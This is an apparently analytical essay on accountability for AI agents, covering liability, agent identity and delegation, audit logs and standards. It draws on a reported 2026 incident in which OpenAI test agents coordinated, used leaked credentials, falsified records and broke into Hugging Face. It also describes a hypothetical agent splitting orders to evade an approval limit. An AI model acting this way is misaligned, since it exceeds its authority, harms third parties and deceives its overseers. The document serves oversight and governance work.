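Investigators face the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980 when writing about government officials. When hundreds contribute to an outcome, nearly all of them can truthfully say that it would have happened without them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says the agents built a "sprawling hierarchy", which suggests that one of them was in charge. The agent closest to that role was the second PHASEONE agent, which took over PHASEONE10841's notes on 9 July. But it sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging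 Face.

Many people also contributed. ExploitGym's developers unintentionally included impossible tasks, OpenAI's engineers connected the agents to a shared store, and somebody left login details for Hugging Face on the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. Some of these human decisions pass the but-for test more clearly than anything an agent did. For example, if OpenAI had given each agent a separate store, the agents would probably not have found each other.

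For repair, it is often more useful to ask which component to change than which agent was responsible. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, and most copies in the same position did much the same thing, so deleting agent 38148c would have fixed nothing. There are also far fewer components than agents to test. Suppose the possible causes are the model, the impossible tasks, the shared store and the lack of a monitor that could stop the agents. An investigator can rerun a smaller version of the test for each of the 16 combinations of these factors switched on or off, then calculate exact Shapley values for all four.

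OpenAI has published one such comparison. CyberScoop quotes its finding that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the harness and instructions of the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but these results help identify specific repairs, which a list of the 700 agents involved would not do.

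Comparing components is much harder when the agents belong to different firms. Investigators cannot rerun the combinations if each firm controls one component and keeps it secret, as trading firms did after the Flash Crash.

### Making the firm responsible

The law can get around the problem of many hands by holding an organisation responsible without identifying the individual at fault. In *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and injured a man in the street. He could not show which worker had been careless. The court decided that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody is negligent, so the owner had to prove that there had been no negligence.

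Courts can treat a firm's agents in a similar way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. According to the tribunal, the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and said the airline was responsible for everything on its website, a decision it could reach without knowing why the chatbot had made the mistake.

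CyberScoop reports that in August 2026, 15 US state attorneys general also asked OpenAI directly for more details about the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

If several firms are involved, a court may be able to hold them liable without knowing which one caused the damage. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he had not fired the shot. By the same reasoning, two companies whose agents had both acted carelessly could not avoid liability by blaming each other. But both hunters had been careless, and it is less clear what a court should do with 50 companies whose agents each did something harmless on its own.

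The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove because the technology is so complex. The rules mostly concern manufacturers, so a company that uses somebody else's agent will often face ordinary negligence law.

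Making the firm liable settles who compensates the victim. It also gives the firm a reason to keep good records and look for the fault itself, since it will pay again if the failure recurs. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much the firm has to pay. The tribunal awarded the Air Canada passenger about C$650 in damages, and an airline could pay that many times before the claims cost more than investigating the chatbot.

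After a firm pays compensation, somebody still has to find and fix the prompt, permission or model that caused the failure, and the firm may be unable to do so itself. For example, a travel company that rents its model from a supplier can add a check, but it can't retrain the model. If the supplier never learns about the failure, the fault remains in the agents of every other company that uses the model.

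A victim also has to know which firm to pursue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI claimed responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had logs that tied the attack to its own test. The owner of an agent in the open setting may have no such logs, or may prefer to say nothing.

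## What would an identity for each agent have to prove?

A victim can pursue the right firm only if something links the harmful agent to that firm. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents signed their messages with names they had chosen, which would have proved nothing to an outsider. A reliable identity has to come from somebody other than the agent. It also has to make clear what it refers to, because "the agent" can mean several things.

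### Five things an identifier can name

Suppose the office manager of a publishing company asks a purchasing agent to buy 40 chairs and have them delivered, for at most $8,000. A software company runs the agent on a model it rents from an AI developer. To save time, the agent starts a copy of itself, and each copy contacts half the suppliers. The agent also hires another company's delivery agent. The two copies fail to coordinate, and each orders 40 chairs.

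| What the identifier names | In this example | What it helps somebody find out |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | The copy that placed the second order | Which process to stop |
| Design | The purchasing agent's instructions, tools and software version | Which other agents will probably make the same mistake |
| Model | The AI developer's model and its version | Whether unrelated products could share the fault |
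| Operator | The software company | Who can stop the agent and search its logs |
| Principal | The publisher | Who authorised the purchase and may have to pay |

The two copies differ only in the first row. If a supplier blocks the design, it turns away every other customer who uses the same product, but if it blocks only one instance, the agent can start another with a new identifier. The delivery agent has a different design and operator, but on this job it is still working for the publisher.

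Some proposals already separate these things. *AICID* (2026), a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to research papers, has separate fields for the agent, its base model and version, and the human operator. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends tying a short-lived identity to signatures of the agent's code and model, and rechecking that identity before each critical operation. That could prove which code and model are running, but not who gave the agent its task.

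### Identifying one running copy

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for identifying each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it, because two instances can behave differently after different instructions or an attack. Each ID has one part shared by all instances of the system and one part unique to the instance. The ID also contains or links to other information, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to that plane's maintenance history. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of the instance's "ancestors" and "descendants".

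The family links are meant to handle copying. When a session splits into two branches, each gets a new ID linked to the original. A saved session keeps its ID when the user reopens it, because its earlier behaviour is still relevant. In the chair example, an investigator could see that both orders came from the same family of instances.

Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent makes scam phone calls through sub-agents at several AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and when victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. They concede that the police could probably trace the user through internet addresses too, so IDs might only save time. A scammer could also use sub-agents without IDs, unless the telephone company refuses to connect their calls. Even honest operators will miss some links, since a user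 can paste the text of one session into another by hand.

An ID is useful as evidence only if nobody can alter it in transit, forge a new one, or attach a genuine one to the wrong agent without being detected. Digital signatures deal with alteration and forgery. The issuer signs the ID with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed. But a signature doesn't stop someone from copying a genuine ID and attaching it to another agent. To address this, Chan and colleagues suggest tying the ID cryptographically to the instance's output. A service can also ask the agent to sign something new with a key that only the real agent should hold.

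*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Identity binding connects an agent to a person or company that the law recognises. Certification supports claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data. The ID identifies the particular instance and can link to its identity binding and certificates. Because these parts are separate, a supplier can learn that someone is accountable for an agent without learning who. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when somebody needs to take legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

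### A chain of permission

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, work out how an agent could prove that somebody authorised its actions. They build on two systems that are already common on the web. OAuth lets one service use another on a person's behalf without having their password, as when an online calendar reads flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is, and many "sign in with Google" buttons use it. For the chairs, the chain could work like this:

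1. The office manager signs in to an identity provider, the service that handles the publisher's logins. It issues a signed token with information about her.
2. She registers the purchasing agent with the provider, or the software company does so automatically. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token that lets the agent buy chairs from approved suppliers and arrange delivery, for at most $8,000, until Friday evening. The token contains a digital fingerprint of each of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent.
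4. The purchasing agent gives the delivery agent a narrower token. It allows one delivery to the publisher's address, for at most $300, and expires on Thursday.
5. The haulage company checks the signatures, the expiry dates and whether anybody has cancelled a token. It also checks that the booking is within the delivery agent's limits.
6. If the manager changes her mind, she revokes the delegation token, and the delivery agent's token should stop working too.

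At each link, the new permissions have to be a subset of the old ones:

delivery agent's permissions ⊆ purchasing agent's permissions ⊆ manager's permissions

Software can check this for a spending limit or a list of suppliers, but not for an instruction like "choose a sensible delivery option". South and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing limits on resources, such as accounts, files and websites, and using plain-language limits on tasks only as guidance. They suggest that a language model could translate the user's wishes into formal rules for the user to approve, but acknowledge that users may overlook a subtle mistake.

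The paper develops the hand-off between agents less fully than the rest of its proposal. In its example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes the user's limits in ordinary language. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one table, and the user or the first agent approves it. If the first agent approves it based on its own reading of the user's limits, a misunderstanding could pass down the whole chain with valid signatures.

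In the duplicate chair example, if the copy of the purchasing agent also has the original's secret key, it can use the same delegation token. Two suppliers that check separately would then accept two $7,500 orders, because each is below the $8,000 limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving each order's amount from a shared total before issuing a single-use permission. The first order would leave $500, so the second would fail. The publisher would need one system to keep the running total across all copies of the agent.

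How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on whether services accept a token until it expires or check with the issuer each time an agent uses it. In the billion-agent example, each agent takes about nine actions an hour, so a service that waits for expiry could allow up to nine more actions after somebody revokes a one-hour token, and up to 217 with a 24-hour token. If a faulty design has a million copies, they can take about nine million actions in one hour. Checking each time avoids most of this delay, but it also shows the issuer which services each agent uses.

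A verified chain could help settle who pays. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by an agent's actions if outsiders reasonably believe the agent has permission. South and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents. With a delegation token, a supplier can check the agent's permission instead of relying on appearances.

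### Drafts and deployed practice

Many of the parts needed for such a chain exist, but the standards for using them with agents are mostly unfinished.

| Work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | In wide use for people and ordinary apps |
| SPIFFE, which gives running programs short-lived identities | In use inside companies |
| US guidelines on protecting login tokens | Final since September |
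| WIMSE, for programs' identities across different systems | Emerging standards |
| Transaction Tokens, for narrowing authority along a chain of calls | Specification in development |
| US government project on agent identity | Draft concept paper and blog posts, with practical guidance to come |

The project belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. NIST published its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in February. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST then began a series of posts. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher and Galluzzo, 2026), appeared in August and describes bad habits that companies are repeating with agents.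 The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. NIST (2026) also finalised its draft guidelines on protecting tokens in September.

The NIST project is mainly about agents inside a company and currently leaves out the most difficult case, outside agents from untrusted sources. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the project does not aim to manage access for these agents, though later versions might.

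The OAuth and WIMSE working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held a joint session at a meeting in San Francisco in November. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that they discussed an old ambiguity in OAuth about whether a client identifier names a piece of software or one running instance of it. This ambiguity affects the copied purchasing agent. Another session dealt with tracing what agents do on other people's behalf.

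Payment companies have moved faster with their own protocols. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's protocol records the user's permission in a signed mandate that includes a fingerprint of the transaction, so an agent can't get approval for one basket and buy another. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for checkout, and Visa has one that identifies agents to merchants.

In practice, people are much less careful. They give agents their own login details, which Fisher and Galluzzo call "a common pattern". Developers also give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who finds them, and often leave the keys unprotected in files and logs. In an example from South and colleagues, an agent logs in to a medical portal as a doctor, so the portal treats it as able to watch a specialist's video. The agent can only read text, so the doctor relies on a diagnosis that ignores the video. The agent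 could have disclosed this limit to the portal through a separate identity.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of agents use borrowed credentials. The closest figure is that only 22% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Shaping Tomorrow's *Identity Before Capability* (2026) takes this figure from Okta, which sells identity software and benefits if the number is low. The figure also counts organisations rather than agents, and an organisation in the other 78% might still give each agent a separate key. There is clearer evidence that the US government is behind. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities.

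### What a valid identity leaves open

Software can create a thousand identities as easily as one. If a shop allows each agent 100 free requests a day, somebody with 10,000 agent identities gets a million. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The usual defence is to apply the limit to a verified person or company, so that all 10,000 agents share the same 100 requests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts that platforms will want this, and cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming synthetic music from fake accounts. Verification makes false identities more expensive, but a determined attacker can still register shell companies or pay people to lend their names.

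Attackers can also steal credentials. A stolen token is much less useful if it expires quickly and its user must prove that they hold the matching key. These measures don't help when an attacker plants instructions that the real agent obeys, because the agent then misuses its own valid credentials. Agents can steal credentials too. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent found working login details on the internet, which would have pointed to the account's owner rather than to OpenAI.

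An identity also can't show that an agent will behave well. The booking agent could have presented perfect credentials while buying a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Certificates are supposed to add this assurance, but they have a poor precedent. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, often without making the checks it claimed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a 2009 study by Edelman which found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others, probably because bad sites had more to gain from a badge. Even if the issuer makes its checks, a service could learn very little from a certificate. *AgentDID* (2026) gives an example credential with a score of 0.785 on a test of agents' planning and use of tools, but a supplier couldn't tell from that score whether the agent is about to place the same order twice.

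The reply is that identity helps mostly after something has gone wrong. A supplier can't foresee the duplicate order, but it can bill the right company, which then has a reason to fix the agent. This reply is convincing for mistakes that money can put right, but weak when the harm is irreversible or the principal has no money.

Privacy is the strongest objection to identifying every agent. Flanagan describes somebody who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. If services can connect the agent's requests, they can learn all of that, whereas a person who visits airline websites reveals only that they may travel. South and colleagues warn that identity providers could also track agents across every service that relies on those providers.

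An agent can protect its user's privacy by using a different identifier with each service, or by proving one fact, such as that a verified adult authorised it, without revealing anything else. But one of the main reasons for having IDs is to let services notice when the same agent has harmed all of them, and separate identifiers prevent this. The best compromise is probably an intermediary that can connect the identifiers when a court orders it to, although its records would be valuable to hackers and to governments that ignore the courts.

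Whoever issues identities can also refuse them. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that people who run their own agents could lose access to services, or have to rent agents from a large company. It suggests copying Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt only checks that an applicant controls a web address, so one person can get certificates for many addresses. An equally open issuer for agents would make false identities easy to get again.

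*AgentDID* uses decentralised identifiers and several qualified issuers instead of one central registry. A service still has to decide which issuers to trust, and most would probably accept the same few. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that systems tend to fail at governing this kind of trust, for example through improvised lists of trusted parties and weak revocation, and that this matters more when agents cross organisations.

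Given these risks, requiring an ID for every agent seems excessive. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments with IDs in settings where agents make large payments or contact people. It also recommends that services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with lower limits on how much they can do.

### How much work identity saves an overseer

In the singular setting, identity mostly makes it easier to clean up old access and attribute actions. When an employee leaves, the company can find the agents that still act in their name and cancel their tokens. If something goes wrong, it can tell whether a person or an agent used an account. Companies can do all this with existing tools if they stop staff from sharing their passwords with agents.

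Identity saves much less monitoring. Even if permission checks blocked half of the harmful actions in the billion-agent fleet, the reviewers' workload would barely change, because nearly all of the alarms are false. Identity reduces that workload only if it lets the company monitor fewer actions, such as only the irreversible ones. Tokens that rule out irreversible actions for most agents would make this safer, since the company would not have to rely on a model to recognise every such action.

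Agent identities help most in the federated setting. Firms that have agreed on issuers and formats can check each other's agents without sharing all their internal records, and a buyer can't easily deny an order that carries its signed permission. This resembles a stock market, where customers are known and brokers are accountable. Many disputes would remain. For example, both firms in the coffee order could have signed it correctly while one meant 18 bags and the other meant 18 crates.

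Identity helps least in open settings, where the agents that most need watching have the best reason not to identify themselves. A service can give agents with good credentials better access and concentrate its checks on the rest, but it first has to recognise which visitors are agents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* points out that existing bot-detection tools are designed to block automation, not to confirm that a person authorised it. A public forum that demands credentials from agents will still admit any agent that passes for a person, whereas a bank can refuse to move money without credentials.

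## What should agents' logs record, and who should keep them?

A bank can turn away an agent that has no credentials, but if an agent with valid credentials moves the wrong amount, the bank needs a record of what happened. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activity automatically, which arguably makes an agent's actions easier to inspect than a person's.

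Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early case for activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They wanted both the company running an agent and the companies whose tools it uses to keep logs. The operator can see how a tool's answer changed the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider can see what agents are doing to its service. The paper left open how much detail the law should require, since more detailed logs cost more and intrude further on users' privacy.

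### What one entry needs

In the chair example, the purchasing agent split the job with a copy of itself, and each ordered 40 chairs. This is an invented log entry for the second order.

| Field | Entry | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent, copy 2 | Which copy to stop |
| Principal | The publisher | Who has to pay or cancel |
| Input | "Get quotes from suppliers 21 to 40" | Whether anyone told the copy to order |
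| Tool call | Order 40 chairs for $7,500 | What the copy asked for |
| Result | Supplier accepts | Whether 40 or 80 chairs are coming |
| Time | 14:03:20 | Which order came first |
| Parent task | Job 118, from the original agent | Whether this is a duplicate or a separate request |

The input matters most for deciding what to fix. Here the copy went beyond its instructions, so the software company should remove its permission to place orders. If the original agent had told it to "order the chairs", the company would need to fix how the original agent divides up work. But inputs are also the longest and most private part of the log, so companies have good reasons to leave them out.

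Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, would also record every change in an agent's permissions. If the office manager raised the spending limit at two o'clock, a $9,000 order would have broken the rules at one o'clock but not at three. Their main example resembles the travel booking but involves three companies. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket they can't cancel. Unless the three sets of records share an identifier, the user can't tell whose agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

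### Making changes visible

A log is weak evidence if its owner can quietly edit it. The usual protection is a hash, a short code that a standard function computes from a text. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different code. In the format that Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes, each record contains the hash of the one before:

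hash stored in record N = SHA-256(record N − 1)

Suppose somebody changes the price in record 2 from $7,500 to $5,700. The hash of record 2 changes, so it no longer matches the one stored in record 3. They can update the hash stored in record 3, but that changes record 3's own hash, so they have to update record 4 as well, and so on to the end of the log.

A company that controls the whole log can do all this in seconds. It therefore has to put the latest hash where it can't alter it, for example by publishing it or giving it to an auditor every hour. Anyone who holds that hash can then detect a change to any earlier record.

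Checking the records against a published hash can prove that nobody has altered them since the hash left the company, but not that they were true when written. A false entry still gets a valid hash, so a hash chain would have preserved the records that agents falsified in the July 2026 incident. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged, and a company that publishes a hash every hour has up to an hour to rewrite its newest records.

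A second log, kept by someone other than the agent, helps auditors find false and missing entries. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each service to record requests as they arrive, whatever the agent reports. If the agent's log has an order for 40 chairs and the supplier's has one for 80, an auditor knows that something is wrong. They acknowledge that this fails if the service refuses to keep records or if everyone involved colludes.

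Checking a chain means recomputing every record's hash, which is slow for a large log. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until one hash is left. To prove that one action is among the 217 billion that the billion-agent fleet takes in a day, a company has to hand over only 38 hashes, about 1.2 kilobytes, and none of the other records. Microsoft already has a toolkit that companies running agents can use to check a whole log or produce this kind of proof for a single entry.

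### Certificate Transparency

The best-known working example protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Many organisations issue certificates, and most can issue one for any site. In 2011 an attacker broke into one issuer, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and created a false certificate for Google, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran.

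Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees. An issuer sends each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to list it. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without promises from at least two logs. The logs now hold billions of certificates. The largest issuer, Let's Encrypt, was adding about 10 million a day by late 2025.

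The logs have helped people find serious errors. In 2015 Google noticed that Symantec, then a major issuer, had created certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec found 23 improper test certificates in its first review. Google found more after a few minutes of searching the logs, and Symantec eventually admitted to over 2,600. Browsers later stopped trusting its certificates.

Logs help catch problems only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in the public logs, and Cloudflare offers a service that warns customers about this problem, but it didn't notice them until September 2025. It blamed gaps in its own alerts and too much noise.

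Logs can also break. In 2021, a single wrong bit in a log run by the company DigiCert meant that its records no longer matched the hashes it had published, and the log had to stop accepting certificates. Requiring each certificate to be recorded in two logs limits the damage from such failures.

Certificate Transparency has two advantages that agents' logs lack. Certificates are already public, so logging them reveals little, and browsers can refuse any certificate that isn't in the logs. A payment network could similarly refuse any purchase by an agent that lacks proof of logging, but many other actions, such as writing in a shared document, have no such gatekeeper.

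### What it costs to keep and read the logs

The table shows the billion-agent fleet's storage costs if it kept every record for six months at one cent per gigabyte per month, roughly what cloud companies charge for rarely opened data. The smallest record size, about 200 bytes, is that of the minimal record in *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a rival to Sharif's format. The largest, 64 kilobytes, is the maximum Sharif advises.

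| Size of each record | Data a day | Data held | Storage cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bytes | 43 terabytes | 7.9 petabytes | $1 million |
| 4 kilobytes | 870 terabytes | 159 petabytes | $19 million |
| 64 kilobytes | 14 petabytes | 2.5 exabytes | $305 million |

The middle row is probably closest to this fleet. At $1 per million tokens, its $68 billion budget buys about 860 tokens per action, or about 3.4 kilobytes of text. Storing even the largest records would add less than 0.5% to the budget, although services that make logs searchable cost far more than plain storage.

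Reading records costs much more than storing them. If a language model read every 4-kilobyte record at the same token price, it would cost about $79 billion a year, which is more than running the agents. Wijk and colleagues spent about $300 per transcript on AI analysis. At that rate, analyzing each of the fleet's 21,700 harmful actions a day would cost $2.4 billion a year, assuming somebody had already found them. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore seem right that processing full records is impractical, but storage is cheap enough for most companies to keep much more than they will ever read.

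One kind of selective logging keeps a short record of every action and the full text only of important ones. If the fleet kept a 200-byte record of every action and 64 kilobytes of text for each of the 0.8% that appear irreversible, it would store about 1% as much as if it kept all the text. But the mistake that leads to an irreversible action may come dozens of steps earlier, judging by the long failures that Zhang and colleagues collected, so its full text may not have been kept.

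It would be better to keep all the text briefly and decide later what to delete. The system saves the full text of tasks that end in a complaint, an error or an unusually large payment, and reduces the rest to short records. Holding three days of the largest records costs about $5 million a year.

This works for the duplicate chairs, which somebody will notice by the time they are delivered, but not for harm that takes longer to appear. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens and hires job candidates over a long period. Its bias might become visible only when somebody compares many companies' hiring, long after three days or even six months. They suggest that some logs may have to outlast the agent by a significant time. But privacy law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so somebody has to decide in advance which harms justify keeping it.

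Deleting a record also breaks a hash chain. The simplest solution is to store private text separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that the company can erase the text without breaking the chain. Sharif's format does this for inputs and outputs. However, a hash can only confirm a surviving copy of the text, not recover a lost one. It may also fail to protect a short text, such as a price, because a snooper can hash every likely value until one matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this if the string stays secret.

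### Shared formats at the end of 2026

Investigators can join two companies' logs much more easily if both use the same format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use for tracing ordinary software, is the strongest candidate for a common format. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for details such as the agent's identifier and version, the model, the conversation and the number of tokens. Software should record the instructions and messages only if the company chooses to. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, cited privacy and the size of the data as reasons to let companies stop recording prompts. The agent fields don't include one for the principal, though companies can add their own.

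The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes for agents or language models in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One of these changes renamed the field for the model's supplier, so an investigator who searches for the new name will miss older records. Existing software is supposed to keep using the old version unless somebody switches it, so two companies can both follow OpenTelemetry and still produce logs that don't match. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August.

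The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is at an even earlier stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on this problem, arguing that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of what happens but give investigators no common way to link a user's request to the resulting actions across companies. The IETF declined in July, then gave the topic a session at its November meeting. The agenda ruled out presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group. Engineers were still discussing what to standardise, and a finished standard usually takes years.

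Several people have submitted their own formats to the IETF, which accepts drafts from anyone and has endorsed none of these. Besides Sharif's and Stone's drafts, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes packaging the records for regulators. The drafts also differ on what is essential. Sharif requires eleven fields in every record, including the agent's version and a score for how well its identity has been verified, but does not require the principal.

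### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on logging. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. They probably won't cover most narrow agents, since booking travel or buying chairs is not a high-risk use. The Act doesn't specify a log format or require hash chains.

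American states have concentrated on reporting incidents.

| Law | Who has to report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

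Both laws are about extreme cases. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model resulting in death or injury. A fleet's order for a million unwanted chairs would not meet the definition, and the company running the fleet usually wouldn't be a frontier developer.

The deadlines allow time to report an incident, but often not to explain it. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, with unusually good records, and still had open questions. A short deadline still gives a developer a reason to keep logs that it can search quickly, and an early report lets officials ask the developer to preserve them.

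### One archive or many

When one company runs every agent, it can keep all the logs together, but the choice is harder in the federated setting. A central archive would let an investigator follow a job across companies without asking each one's permission, and no company could lose or withhold its part. But one break-in could expose everyone's logs, and the fight over the Consolidated Audit Trail suggests that firms and the public will resist a central archive even if it holds only trading records.

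Agents' logs reveal far more than trading records do. A supplier that could read the purchasing agent's log would learn that the publisher was willing to pay up to $8,000. The prompts and procedures in a log may also be trade secrets. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over much of people's daily business, information about the agents will also be information about their users. A government could watch those users more easily than it can watch people acting for themselves, because the agents' activity passes through a few companies. Flanagan adds that no single participant in a transaction necessarily needs all this information.

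Attackers would also value the logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz explain that even the identifiers that link records between companies reveal roughly how large a job is, who took part earlier and how the work was organised, which an attacker could use to choose a target. They suggest replacing the list of earlier participants at a company's boundary with a code that only the company can translate. This protects the company, but an investigator again has to ask each company in turn.

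Access to logs can be partial. Chan and colleagues distinguish totals, records without names, and records that identify people. They also distinguish full access, approved searches, and requests for particular records. A regulator could use totals to notice that agents were cancelling unusually many orders, then ask for names only in the cases it investigates. But investigators may not know what to request, just as Wijk and colleagues did not know at first that PHASEONE was an agent.

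For agents that work across companies, the best arrangement is probably for each company to keep its own log text, regularly lodge hashes of it with an outsider, and hold the records for an agreed period. Each side could also send the other a copy of its records, as Kühlewind and Birkholz describe. A company that deleted its log after a dispute would then know that the other side still had a copy. Courts would need the power to order companies to produce the text, and investigators would work more slowly than with a single archive.

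This depends on companies wanting to keep doing business with each other. In the open setting, somebody can run a downloaded model on their own computer and keep no log. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could help spot very large deployments, which use a lot of computing power, but a small one would escape notice. The remaining evidence would come from the services the agent used. A shop's log could show what the agent bought and which account paid, but not what anyone had told it to buy.

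## Can values be specified agent by agent?

An overseer can see from a log that an agent ordered 80 chairs, but can't tell whether that was a mistake without knowing what the agent was supposed to do. Advocates of narrow agents hope that a narrow task needs only a narrow specification. For example, a company that wants flights booked can write a travel policy without working out how to weigh the interests of everyone its business affects.

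Specifying values agent by agent fails if good specifications for each agent don't produce a good result for the whole system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a shop with two agents. The stock agent has to keep products available, and the cash agent has to limit the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent increases its orders, so the cash agent delays them. The stock agent then marks every order as critical. When the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The shop loses its bulk discounts and swings between shortages and surpluses, even though both agents meet their targets.

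Bad targets may explain what happened in the shop, but the same thing can happen when each agent has a reasonable goal, as a simple traffic example shows.

### Two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, and *Resource Augmentation* (Roughgarden, 2020) gives a modern version. Traffic between two towns can take a ring road or a bridge. The ring road always takes, say, an hour. The bridge takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of traffic using it, so it takes no time when empty and an hour when everyone is on it. Each driver is an agent instructed to minimise its own travel time.

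Let x be the share of traffic on the bridge. Whenever x is below 1, the bridge is faster than the ring road, so any agent on the ring road gains by switching. The only stable outcome is for all of them to take the bridge and pay 1. But the average cost of any split is

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 3/4 + (x − 1/2)²

The squared term can't be negative, so the lowest possible average is 3/4 of an hour, when traffic splits evenly. Nobody loses from the even split, since half the agents still take an hour and the rest take half an hour. The split doesn't last, though, because any agent on the ring road can save half an hour by moving to the bridge.

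The price of anarchy measures this loss:

price of anarchy = cost when each agent pursues its own goal / lowest possible cost

The price of anarchy here is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. If there are several stable outcomes, the usual definition uses the worst one, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019).

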